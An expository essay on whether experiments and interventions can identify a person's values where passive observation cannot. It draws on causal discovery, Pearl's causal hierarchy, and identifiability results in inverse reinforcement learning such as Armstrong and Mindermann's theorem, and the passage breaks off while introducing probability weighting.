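# Can Interventions on People Identify Their Values Where Observation Cannot?

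## What it means to identify a person's values, and how experiments identify causes

Economists, psychologists and the engineers behind recommendation systems all try to work out what people value from what they do. But behaviour depends both on what a person values and on how well they reason, plan and resist temptation. Someone who spends an hour on the same app in bed every night may enjoy it, or may wish they were asleep but be unable to stop, and years of complete logs could look the same in both cases.

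Causal science has a similar problem. Two quantities can rise and fall together because the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else causes both, and more observation often fails to show which. Researchers usually address this with an experiment, in which they set one quantity themselves and see whether the other changes. With values, an experimenter can change a person's situation, the wording of a choice, the information available or the consequences that follow, but it is an open question whether any such change can separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

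Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it, thinking the guest wants more, when the guest was hoping the bowl would go away. In their model of browsing, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self takes the next one with some probability, and otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. A long session can therefore come from a reflective self that still wants more or from an impulsive self that usually takes the next item. A platform that records only session length cannot distinguish these cases, and a randomised comparison of two designs does not help if session length is still the only measure.

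The model also assumes that the reflective self decides whether to open the app. If it does, opening the app every night is evidence that the person expects to gain from it. But if opening the app is also habitual, doing so every night is evidence of very little. Either way, the conclusion about values depends on both the log and an assumption about what drives the person's behavior.

### Reward functions, planners and policies

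The machine learning paper *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person in two parts. The *reward function*, R, describes what the person values by giving every action in every state a number, which in the paper's set-up lies between −1 and 1. The *planner*, p, is everything that turns a reward function into behaviour, including beliefs, biases and limits of attention. Together they produce a *policy*, π = p(R), which is the full rule for what the person does in each situation. Any planner and reward function that together produce a given policy form a *decomposition* of it.

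At least two decompositions fit the person who opens the app every night. One pairs a reward of +1 for opening the app with a planner that always picks the best action available. The other pairs a reward of −1 for opening it with a planner that reaches for the phone whenever the phone is near. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, without assumptions about the planner, every reward function fits every policy. They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are premises about what counts as a value or an error and cannot be derived from behaviour alone.

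Data *identify* an answer when, together with the stated assumptions, they rule out every other answer, or leave only one class of equivalent answers. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) defines this in terms of a class of models. If the quantity of interest has the same value in every model in the class that would produce the same distribution of data as the true one, the data identify it. For values, the models are planner–reward pairs and the data are a policy, so the policy identifies the reward if R is the same in every permitted pair with p(R) = π. Whether it is depends heavily on the choice of class, but not on sample size, because the definition assumes unlimited data.

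The usual way to narrow the class is to assume a planner outright. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the practice of inferring a reward function from behaviour, and most of its methods assume that the person is optimal or nearly so. A common version of "nearly" is the *Boltzmann-rational* planner, which chooses better options more often, in proportion to the exponential of their value:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b))

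Here Q(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of whatever follows, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the person's choice depends on Q. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best option.

Suppose the app user can either open the app or sleep, and opens the app on nine nights out of ten. Under the formula, β times the difference in value must then equal the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. A value difference of 2.2 with β = 1 fits, and so does a difference of 0.22 with β = 10, so an analyst has to fix β before the size of the preference means anything. The direction of the preference is the same for every positive β, but only because the formula assumes that people more often choose what they value more. This assumption rules out the hypothesis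 that the user values sleep more but cannot stop opening the app, so an analyst will mistake a steady error for a steady preference. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this objection to noisy rationality in general, because people err in systematic ways and repeated errors distort the inference.

Even with a correct model of the planner, an analyst cannot fully determine the reward function from behaviour under one set of conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a Boltzmann-rational agent whose policy, environment and β the observer knows perfectly. They show that one can assign any long-run value to each state and still find a reward function that yields the observed policy. With n states and k actions per state, a reward function consists of n × k numbers, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent ones because the probabilities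 in each state must sum to one. That leaves n numbers undetermined. The observer can recover the reward function, up to an added constant that doesn't affect the agent's choices, from the same agent's behaviour under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. Varying the conditions can therefore remove the ambiguity, at least when the planner is known.

### One table, two explanations

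The causal case is easier to see with numbers. Consider a different person, who opens the app on about half of all nights. Let X = 1 on nights when they open it and Y = 1 on nights when they lie awake past midnight. A long spell of *passive observation*, which means recording what someone does without setting any of the conditions they act under, yields these proportions:

| | Awake (Y = 1) | Asleep (Y = 0) |
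|---|---|---|
| Opens the app (X = 1) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Does not open it (X = 0) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose a person lies awake on 80 percent of the nights they use an app. The app may be keeping them awake. To model this, suppose a coin flip determines whether they use the app (X), and whether they lie awake (Y) matches X with probability 0.8. The two matching combinations, in which they do both or neither, each have probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the other two each have probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. But sleeplessness may instead lead them to use the app. If a coin flip determines Y, and X matches Y with probability 0.8, the four probabilities are the same. Observing a thousand more nights would give more precise estimates of these probabilities, but no evidence for one explanation over the other.

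In an *intervention*, an experimenter sets a condition from outside, ideally at random, and records the response. For example, a lottery could pick some nights on which the person must open the app, whether or not they want to. If the app keeps them up, the link from X to Y still operates, and they lie awake on those nights with probability 0.8. If sleeplessness sends them to the app, the lottery breaks the only link between the two, and they lie awake with probability 0.5, as on any other night. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(Y = 1 | X = 1), the probability after seeing X = 1, is 0.8 under both explanations. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), the probability after setting X to 1, is 0.8 if the app causes the sleeplessness and 0.5 if sleeplessness causes the app use. A few dozen lottery nights would be enough to tell the two explanations apart.

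If the result is 0.5, stress could still be causing both the browsing and the sleeplessness, with neither affecting the other. If stress is present on a random half of nights, and X and Y each match it with probability of about 0.89, the table is the same and setting X = 1 still gives 0.5. To test this, the experimenter has to intervene on Y by keeping the person awake on randomly chosen nights and seeing whether they open the app on 80 percent of them or on half.

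### Markov equivalence and the number of experiments

Statisticians draw such accounts as graphs, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Two graphs without feedback loops are *Markov equivalent* when they imply the same independences among the variables, including those that appear only when other variables are held fixed. The graphs "app causes sleeplessness" and "sleeplessness causes app" are equivalent because neither implies any independence.

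Graphs with three variables can also fall in the same class. Suppose boredom leads to app use and app use leads to lying awake. Boredom and lying awake then go together, but the association vanishes among nights with the same app use. The same is true if both arrows are reversed, or if app use causes both boredom and sleeplessness. Relieving boredom would improve sleep only in the first case. A single experiment that randomises app use separates all three graphs, as Eberhardt (2013) explains for graphs of this form in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*. If boredom starts the chain, its association with app use disappears. If sleeplessness starts it, the association between sleeplessness and app use disappears. If app use causes both, both associations survive.

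Observation can sometimes reveal the direction of causation. If boredom and incoming messages are unrelated and each leads a person to open the app, no other graph on those three variables produces the same pattern of independences. An analyst can also infer direction by making stronger assumptions, though the conclusion is then only as reliable as those assumptions. Ni reviews methods that recover every arrow from passive data if the relations are linear, the noise does not follow a bell curve and nothing unmeasured affects two variables at once.

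When such assumptions are not available, N − 1 experiments that each randomise one variable are enough to find the true causal graph among N variables, for any N above two, and in the worst case that many are necessary. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004) proved this in *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*. Passive observation is less informative. For three variables there are 25 possible graphs without feedback, and observation can only sort them into 11 equivalence classes. The textbook practice of studying each pair of variables while holding all the others at every possible combination of values could need 295,245 experiments for ten genes with three levels of activity each, whereas nine are enough if each randomises one gene. Two variables are an exception because they can require two experiments. If randomising X has no effect on Y, either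 Y causes X or the two are unconnected, and the experiment can't distinguish these cases because randomising X removes any influence Y has on it.

Randomising many variables at once greatly reduces the number of experiments needed. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012; first published in 2005) proves a bound of log₂(N) + 1 for N variables, rounded down. Experimenters randomise half of the variables, then half of each half, and so on, until every pair has been in an experiment that randomised exactly one of the two. One round of passive observation then shows which pairs are directly connected. For eight variables this takes four rounds instead of seven, and for a thousand variables ten instead of 999.

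These results assume perfect data, no feedback, and no unmeasured common causes. The last assumption causes problems discussed below.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Questions about *seeing* are about what to expect after observing something. Questions about *doing* are about what would happen if one intervened. Questions about *imagining* start from what happened in a particular case and are about what would have happened in that case had things gone differently.

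*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example in which the levels yield different answers. Among patients who took a drug, 74 percent survived, compared with 32 percent of those who did not. Yet if everyone were given the drug, 25 percent would survive, and if no one were, 40 percent would. The figures differ because doctors had been prescribing the drug mostly to patients with a natural resistance to the disease, whom it helped, while it harmed the rest. A question at the level of imagining is what share of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug. Here it is about 2 percent. No experiment could have measured that share directly, because patients who died untreated cannot be given the drug afterward. Bareinboim and colleagues could calculate it only because they had specified the full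 mechanism.

Their *causal hierarchy theorem* makes the separation general. Every causal system has a counterpart that matches it in everything one could observe but differs in what would happen under some intervention. Nearly every system also has a counterpart that matches it in the result of every possible experiment but differs in some answer at the level of imagining. "Nearly every" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. For example, suppose that half of the patients given a drug in a trial recover, and so do half of those not given it. This result is consistent with the drug doing nothing, and also with it curing everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and preventing the recovery of everyone else.

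The theorem concerns what data can show without added assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues state that it does not rule out causal inference, and much of their paper shows how partial knowledge of the mechanisms makes it possible to answer questions about doing from data about seeing. The level of imagining is hard to avoid when studying values, because we often want to know what a person would want after a good night's sleep or with better information.

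### What the experimenter takes for granted

The lottery in the app example worked because it was supposed to act directly on X and nothing else. In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines define an intervention as an outside influence that has no causes inside the system, acts directly only on its target, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. A hard intervention, such as random assignment, takes complete control of the target and cuts it off from its usual causes. A soft intervention, such as adding $10,000 to everybody's income, shifts the target while its usual causes continue to affect it. Under the same ideal conditions, soft interventions on many variables at once can reveal a whole causal graph in a single experiment, though they require more data.

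The experimenter must therefore know what the intervention changed. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* gives the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of one component that protects against heart disease and another that promotes it. A treatment can set the total to a given level by changing either component, and its effect on the heart depends on which one it changes, so "the effect of total cholesterol" has no single value. Recent mathematical work loosens the requirement somewhat. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) show in *Beyond identifiability* that, under their modelling assumptions, an analyst can recover both hidden causal structure and the interventions' targets from a small number of interventions whose targets are initially unknown.

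The next premise is that the intervention changes nothing else. In the study of values, this becomes the *invariance assumption* that an intervention changes one part of the person, such as the planner, and leaves another, the reward function, unchanged. Even the lottery could violate the premise. Being ordered to open an app at midnight might annoy a person enough to keep them awake, in which case the 0.8 would reflect the order as well as the app. Researchers call interventions that change several things at once "fat-handed", and they are hard to avoid with people.

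The experimenter must also measure the variables that matter. Eberhardt describes two causal graphs that differ by one arrow, each with three measured variables and unmeasured common causes. He gives numerical versions that produce exactly the same results under passive observation and under every experiment that sets a single variable. Setting two variables at once distinguishes them. But he also constructs a variant in which no experiment on the measured variables, whether it sets one variable or several, reveals the extra arrow. If the relations are linear, experiments that set one variable at a time are enough. Eberhardt concludes that experiments alone are not a gold standard, because what they can show depends on what one already assumes about the system.

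### Two hidden parts

A forum post, *Problems with learning values from observation*, applies the causal worry to values. It describes an imaginary brain chemical that produces happiness and, at high levels, smiles. A machine that could only watch would notice that smiling people report being happy, and might wrongly infer that smiling helps make them happy. One reader objected that the example was about a causal relationship and had nothing to do with values. The objection is a good one, because finding out what makes a person happy is ordinary causal inference, with quantities that one can measure and sometimes set. Finding out whether the nightly hour on the app reflects a preference or a lapse is a different problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner, neither of which is observed, from the behavior they jointly produce.

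Interventions can sometimes recover hidden variables. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 result by Squires and colleagues for systems in which the observed data are a linear mixture of hidden causes. One perfect intervention on each hidden variable is enough to recover them all, and in the worst case that many are needed. With values, the planner maps the reward function to behaviour, and unless it is restricted it may be any function, not just a linear one. Nobody knows how to perform a perfect intervention on a reward function, either. Eberhardt and Scheines report an argument by the philosopher John Campbell that the same problem applies to mental states generally. One can bring a person to believe something, but the belief will still depend on earlier beliefs and experiences, and if it did not, one could doubt whether this was still the same person.

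Experimenters therefore intervene on things they can reach from outside a person, and then have to argue about which hidden part responded. This can work in a narrow enough setting. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a planned run of bad outcomes can expose one kind of biased user, given a precise model of the bias.

We have no such model for the app user. Suppose an experimenter blocks the app for a month, and afterwards the person uses it for ten minutes a night instead of an hour. The month may have broken a habit without changing the person's values, in which case the old hour was mostly error. Or it may have given them a taste for reading in bed, in which case their values changed and the old hour was what they wanted at the time. The usage logs are identical in both cases, so to choose between them the experimenter needs an invariance assumption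 about a part of the person that nobody measured before or after the month.

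## Why any behaviour fits any values without further assumptions

Every afternoon, an office worker goes to the canteen and takes fruit if she slept well or cake if she is tired. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy, so even if we knew exactly what she would do in every situation, her behaviour wouldn't favour one guess about what she wants over any other. This includes the guess most people would make, that she wants to eat fruit and gives in when her resolve is low.

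For any policy π, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R, so observing π rules out no reward function. The data restrict the planner only slightly more, ruling out only planners that would not produce π under any reward function.

A planner that ignores the reward is an obvious trick, and one could exclude it by hand. Other decompositions would remain. Here are five that fit the office worker:

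| Decomposition | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense (p, R) | Fruit +0.5, cake −0.5 | Takes the more valuable option when rested and the sweeter one when tired |
| Indifferent (p_π, 0) | 0 for everything | Follows the policy whatever the reward |
| Greedy (p_g, R_π) | 1 for whatever she actually takes, 0 for the other | Takes the option with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 for whatever she actually takes, 0 for the other | Takes the option with the lowest immediate reward |
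| Sign-flipped (−p, −R) | Fruit −0.5, cake +0.5 | Takes the less valuable option when rested and the sweeter one when tired |

All five decompositions predict that she will choose fruit on rested days and cake on tired ones. In the indifferent decomposition she wants nothing, in the greedy one every choice she makes is correct, and in the anti-greedy one every choice is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these three *degenerate* because each just copies the policy into the planner or the reward function.

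The sign-flipped decomposition is more troubling because it keeps all the structure of the common-sense one. In this version, the worker wants cake but acts against that desire unless she is too tired to do so. For any planner p and reward R, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π. So every decomposition, including the true one if there is such a thing, has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well.

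This matters to anyone who wants to act on the worker's behalf. Suppose a machine has to stock either cake or fruit for her, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. If it stocks cake when she values fruit at 1 and cake at −1, its *regret*, the shortfall from the best it could have done, is 2, the largest possible. Tossing a coin lowers the expected regret to 1 whichever she prefers, and no other policy has a lower worst-case expected regret. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version of this result from Everitt and colleagues (2017). Whatever policy a machine follows, its regret is at least half the maximum under some reward function. Every reward function fits the person's behaviour, so the machine can't rule that one out.

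### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. Any program for a decomposition becomes a program for the policy if we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, so no decomposition can be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code also turn the policy into any of the degenerate decompositions. For instance, computing the reward function R_π only requires checking whether an action is the one the policy prescribes. The degenerate decompositions are therefore always close to the simplest ones available.

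Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the common-sense decomposition is much more complex than these. A full account of a person's biases has to include many details, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price she will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price she will pay for wine less. It also has to specify what counts as a bias, which people disagree about. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their answer after hearing an argument.

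I find this part of the case weak, and so do some other readers of the paper.

The evidence suggests that the common-sense decomposition is complex, but the conjecture holds only if it is more complex than the shortest program for a person's behaviour. If people do plan towards goals, the shortest program that generates their behaviour may contain a planner and goals. Similarly, one could replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists everything that ever happens, but few physicists conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws.

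This objection does not rule out the sign-flipped decomposition. The instructions "take the largest" and "take the smallest" are about equally long, so a decomposition and its opposite have nearly the same complexity, and the programming language determines which is a few symbols shorter.

That dependence on the choice of language is an objection to the whole argument. One could design a language in which a single character stands for the common-sense decomposition, and simplicity would then select it, but the designer would have to know the right decomposition already. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negation and searching a list of options are short, and they acknowledge that there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. Counting a program's running time as well as its length changes little. The result carries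 over directly for the indifferent planner, and for the greedy and anti-greedy planners if they can read the reward function's source code.

The computer scientist Rohin Shah raises a narrower doubt in a note on a forum post by Armstrong. He says the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the complexity penalties that machine learning engineers use in practice, though he expects those penalties to fail too.

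### Experiments are more behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers experiments too, although they write about an observer who only watches. Let s be the worker's ordinary state, rested or tired, and let f be a condition that an experimenter sets, with f = 0 when the cake is at the front of the counter and f = 1 when the experimenter has moved it to a back shelf. The complete results of the experiment are a rule π(s, f) that gives her action for every pair. This rule is a policy over a larger set of states, and the proof doesn't depend on what the states are. For any reward function over these pairs, the planner that always outputs π(s, f) fits every response to every experiment, including those nobody has run.

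Armstrong and Mindermann use a similar construction to model manipulation. They add a yes-or-no variable to each state to record whether an outside agent has overridden the person's behaviour. Someone who pursues one goal before the override and another after it may have had their values overridden, or they may be fully rational, with a reward function that favours the first goal when the variable is "no" and the second when it is "yes".

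Armstrong's post has a smaller example, a machine in a world with three buttons. The machine presses button 0 until an outsider presses button X. It then presses button 1 until the outsider presses X again, and so on. We know its entire program, and pressing X is an ideally clean intervention. Yet these facts don't settle what it values. It may value pressing button 0, with X acting like coercive brain surgery. It may value pressing button 1, with X freeing it from an annoying social obligation. Or X may switch which button it enjoys.

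An experimenter in the canteen would normally assume that moving the cake doesn't change how much the worker values it. Formally, this invariance assumption is R(s, f, a) = R(s, a) for every f. Suppose the worker is tired, and takes cake when it is at the front but fruit when the cake is at the back. Given the assumption, the change must come from the planner. That excludes some explanations, such as the move having put her off cake. But it excludes no reward function over s and a, because any R(s, a) can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs her observed responses. Some less contrived explanations also fit. She may want fruit but find cake at the front too tempting, or she may want cake but overlook it at the back. If she values one more than the other, one of her two choices was an error, and the experiment doesn't show which.

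To get further, the experimenter needs a normative assumption that ties choice to value. One such assumption is that people choose well in some known condition f*, so that π(s, f*) is the action with the highest R(s, a). If f* is having the cake on the back shelf, where the tired worker takes fruit, then she values fruit at least as much as cake. By the invariance assumption, the same ranking holds when the cake is at the front, so taking it there is an error unless she values the two equally. Without the invariance assumption, her choice of fruit would reveal only what she values when the cake is at the back. Even with both assumptions, the experimenter learns only the ranking, not how much more she values the fruit.

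No experiment on her choices can test the normative assumption, because a planner that picks the worst option in condition f*, paired with the opposite reward function, makes the same predictions. An experiment can still add data. If the canteen always keeps the cake at the front, nobody will have seen what she does when it is somewhere else until an experimenter moves it.

It is unclear how many such assumptions would be needed for a whole person. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples, such as "this is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational", are enough for an algorithm to make sense of psychology papers and fiction and learn the rest from them. In the pessimistic one, the labels fail to generalise because preferences and biases share too many mechanisms in the brain. Moral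 judgements about purity, for example, reuse part of the emotion of disgust. Without any labels, even data on the behaviour of every human being wouldn't help. The algorithm would treat a psychology paper as just another piece of human behaviour, and could explain it by supposing that its author was perfectly rational and had some reason to write those words.

### Looking inside

Evidence about how a person makes decisions can help identify her values when her behaviour alone doesn't, as in an example from Armstrong and Mindermann. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls. If she wants money and goes by the odds, calling makes sense because Bob probably has a weaker hand. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judges his hand by his manner, calling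 also makes sense because she thinks he has the tens. Her call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

If we could read Alice's decision process as a computer program, we could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low. That would settle the question, provided that the variable labelled "probability of winning" really represents the probability of winning. Brains have no such labels, so someone has to supply them. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier version of the forum post, grants that a brain's wiring might be informative, but only with extra assumptions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports the same limit for neural networks, citing existing proofs that hidden variables cannot be recovered from unlabelled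 data without additional structure.

Interventions can supply some of that structure. *Causal representation learning* means recovering hidden causes from the data they produce, such as the positions of objects from the pixels of an image. Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, prove that fixing the hidden variables at chosen values can identify them up to permutation and scaling. With imperfect interventions, each recovered variable may be a mixture of a few of the true ones. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) proves that permutation and scaling are the least ambiguity possible in its setting, because nobody observes the hidden variables directly.

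"Up to permutation" means that the method doesn't reveal which recovered variable is which. "Up to scaling" means that each variable is correct except for an unknown multiplier, which can be negative. Neither matters much with images, because a researcher can look at the picture and see which variable is height and which way is up. With a person, the permutation could swap a value for a bias, and a negative multiplier could turn wanting cake into wanting to avoid it. So even when these methods work perfectly, they can't rule out something very like the sign-flipped decomposition. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) shows that they also need at least one intervention on every hidden variable, and for a person those variables would include the reward function.

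### Restricting the planner

A more practical response is to consider only some planners. Assuming that the worker is Boltzmann-rational with a positive β rules out the sign-flipped decomposition, but it doesn't rule out copying the policy into the reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability always fits perfectly. If she takes cake on 80 percent of tired afternoons, cake gets a reward of log 0.8, about −0.22, and fruit gets log 0.2, about −1.61. With β = 1, the formula turns these rewards back into 80 and 20 percent. Under this reward function every state has the same long-run value, so she has no reason to plan ahead and would behave the same way however her actions affected what came next. Since the planner is known here, experiments in other environments can show whether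 the reward function is just a copy of the policy.

How much we can learn about people's values depends on how closely the assumed planner links choice to value. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still finding out what they like. If the learner's average regret falls to zero over time, an observer can do nearly as well as the learner by guessing that the learner's latest choice is the best. But no method can recover how much better it is, because someone who settles on fruit may value it slightly more than cake or vastly more. If the learner instead converges to Boltzmann-rational choice with a known β, how often they choose each option reveals the size of the differences in value. Both assumptions are normative, because each guarantees that the learner ends up choosing well, or at least choosing better options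 more often.

Early attempts to learn biases along with values made similar assumptions. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, simulated a person walking through a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café and a donut shop. The person may have false beliefs about which places are open, and may discount a reward d steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + kd), which makes nearby temptations disproportionately attractive. A naive person sets off for the café but goes into the donut shop on the way, while a sophisticated one foresees this and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Evans and colleagues then inferred preferences, beliefs and discounting together from the routes.

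In one test, the person ate donuts on two trips out of three and took the long way round to the café on the other. The method gave a 59 percent probability that the person preferred the café, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. Under a model without discounting, the trips implied a preference for donuts, and the detour counted as noise. Of 50 human judges who saw the same trips, 54 percent chose the café, with a margin of error that includes an even split. Closer agreement would still have shown only that the method's normative assumptions match the judges'. The method simulates only people who try to get what they value, so it excludes the possibility that the person is trying to avoid it.

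Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid specifying the biases in advance. They trained a neural network to act as the planner and assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They note that this does not rule out −R, so they added one of two further assumptions. The first is that the observer already knows the person's reward function on some tasks. The second is that the person is close to optimal, which they built in by first training the network to imitate an optimal planner.

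Shah and colleagues tested this on twelve kinds of simulated agents moving around small grids, some short-sighted, some overconfident and some only noisy. They scored each inferred reward function by the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing it, as a share of the maximum. The average score was about 90 percent when some rewards were known and about 85 percent with a near-optimal start. Assuming a Boltzmann-rational agent from the outset gave 80 percent, and assuming an optimal one gave 67 percent. When they dropped the near-optimal start without replacing it, the score fell to roughly zero.

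Yet the version that scored roughly zero was often better at predicting behaviour. For optimal agents in grids with rearranged walls, it predicted 72 percent of actions correctly, against about 63 percent for the versions with the near-optimal start. So a model can predict what an agent will do and still be useless for working out what the agent wants, and testing it on new behaviour won't reveal the problem. The more flexible neural networks also did worse than an exact planning algorithm when the agents were optimal, reaching about 87 percent against 98. Shah and colleagues judged this loss larger than the gain from learning the biases.

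### Welfare from prices alone

With strong enough assumptions, an analyst can sometimes do without an experiment. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, models shoppers who each ignore a product if its price is above a personal threshold. Those who notice it buy it if they prefer it to keeping their money. Patel assumes that all shoppers have the same preferences and income, that everyone notices free goods, and that at least a few shoppers notice the product at any price. The analyst observes the share of shoppers who buy at each of a wide range of prices.

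Suppose the product is worth $3 to everyone. Half of the shoppers always notice it, and each of the others notices it only below a threshold price, with thresholds spread evenly between $0 and $3. As the price rises, sales decline gradually while inattentive shoppers drop out. At $3, the attentive shoppers stop buying too, and sales fall abruptly from half of all shoppers to none. Since the attentive shoppers choose well and share everyone else's preferences, the product must be worth $3 to everyone. If the price rises from $1 to $2, a sixth of shoppers stop buying. Each loses the $2 surplus they had at the old price, which is more than the price increase, because they overlook a product they would still have wanted at $2.

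The result depends heavily on the assumption of shared preferences. Patel proves that any purchases that fit a standard model of fully attentive shoppers with different tastes, in which income doesn't affect the choice, also fit the model of inattentive shoppers with the same tastes. In his example, which fits both models, the share who buy falls steadily from everyone at $0 to nobody at $3, so a rise from $1 to $2 makes a third of shoppers stop buying. If they have different tastes, each loses less than $1, since they stop as soon as the product is no longer worth the price. If they are inattentive, each loses at least $2, and the analyst can give only this lower bound because sales never fall abruptly enough to show where attentive shoppers stopped.

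Patel says it is philosophically unappealing that his method draws conclusions about a shopper's welfare from what other shoppers do. He suggests checking the results, where possible, with experiments that observe the same person's choices under different conditions.

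## Changing the situation a person acts in

Many reward functions can fit a person's behavior in a single setting, even when the analyst knows exactly how the person plans. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent on a grid of squares that always takes the shortest path to a square x and stays there. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, less than x and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Both explanations fit the same paths, so watching the agent on this grid for longer would not distinguish them.

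An experimenter who can put up walls can learn more. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, and all squares other than x and y are worth nothing. If the walls put x 11 steps away and y 4 steps away, and the agent settles at y, then 0.9⁴ · R(y) is at least 0.9¹¹ · R(x), so y is worth at least 0.48 times as much as x. If the agent walks to x in a second maze, where x is 10 steps away and y is still 4, then y is worth at most 0.53 times as much as x, so two mazes are enough to estimate the ratio fairly closely.

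Both results are linear inequalities in the rewards, and this holds for any environment. If π is the best policy in an environment, then for every action a

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, γ is the discount factor, and P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state, so the inequality means that switching to action a for one step never helps. Each experiment adds more of these inequalities, and the remaining candidates are the reward functions that satisfy all of them. The method assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows each maze. It also relies on the invariance assumption that moving a wall doesn't change the reward of any square.

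Amin and Singh call the ambiguity that new environments can remove *experimental unidentifiability*, and the ambiguity that remains *representational unidentifiability*. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number does not change any choice. They regard this as a matter of units, like dollars and cents, and rescale every reward function so that the worst state has value 0 and the best has value 1.

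Amin and Singh also count complete indifference as representational. An agent that values all squares equally may walk anywhere, including to x, so no experiment can rule out indifference. They require their method to be right only about agents that care about something, and allow it to report any values for an indifferent one.

### Measuring a value with lotteries

An experimenter with full control over the environment can measure values as precisely as they like. Suppose the canteen serves fruit, soup and cake, and the office worker, when rested, likes fruit best and cake least. Fruit then has value 1 and cake 0. Suppose also that the true value of soup is 0.61, but the experimenter doesn't know this.

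The experimenter offers her either soup or a ticket that gives her fruit with probability p and cake otherwise. The ticket is worth p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p, so a perfect planner takes it when p is above 0.61, the value of the soup. At p = 0.5 she takes the soup, so it must be worth at least 0.5. The next ticket has p = 0.75, the middle of the remaining range, and she takes it, so the soup is worth at most 0.75. Each choice halves the range, so after seven choices the experimenter knows the soup's value lies between 0.609 and 0.617, a range of 1/128.

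Amin and Singh's algorithm does this for every state at once. It first runs a knockout tournament to find the best state. In each round, the agent chooses between pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates. The algorithm finds the worst state in the same way, then has the agent choose between each remaining state and a lottery over the best and the worst. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For a thousand states and an error of 1/128, 10 environments are enough to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to measure the rest.

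The number of choices is much larger than 27, though, because Amin and Singh assume that the experimenter sees the agent's whole policy in each environment. For a person, that could mean about a thousand decisions per environment. Amin and Singh also call it unrealistic to assume that an experimenter can change an agent's environment arbitrarily.

### When the person misjudges the odds

Now suppose that the worker has the same values but misjudges probabilities. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a formula in 1992 for the weight that people give to a probability p when they choose between gambles:

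w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

For gains, they estimated c at 0.61. With this c, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. For example, a chance of 0.80 gets a weight of about 0.61.

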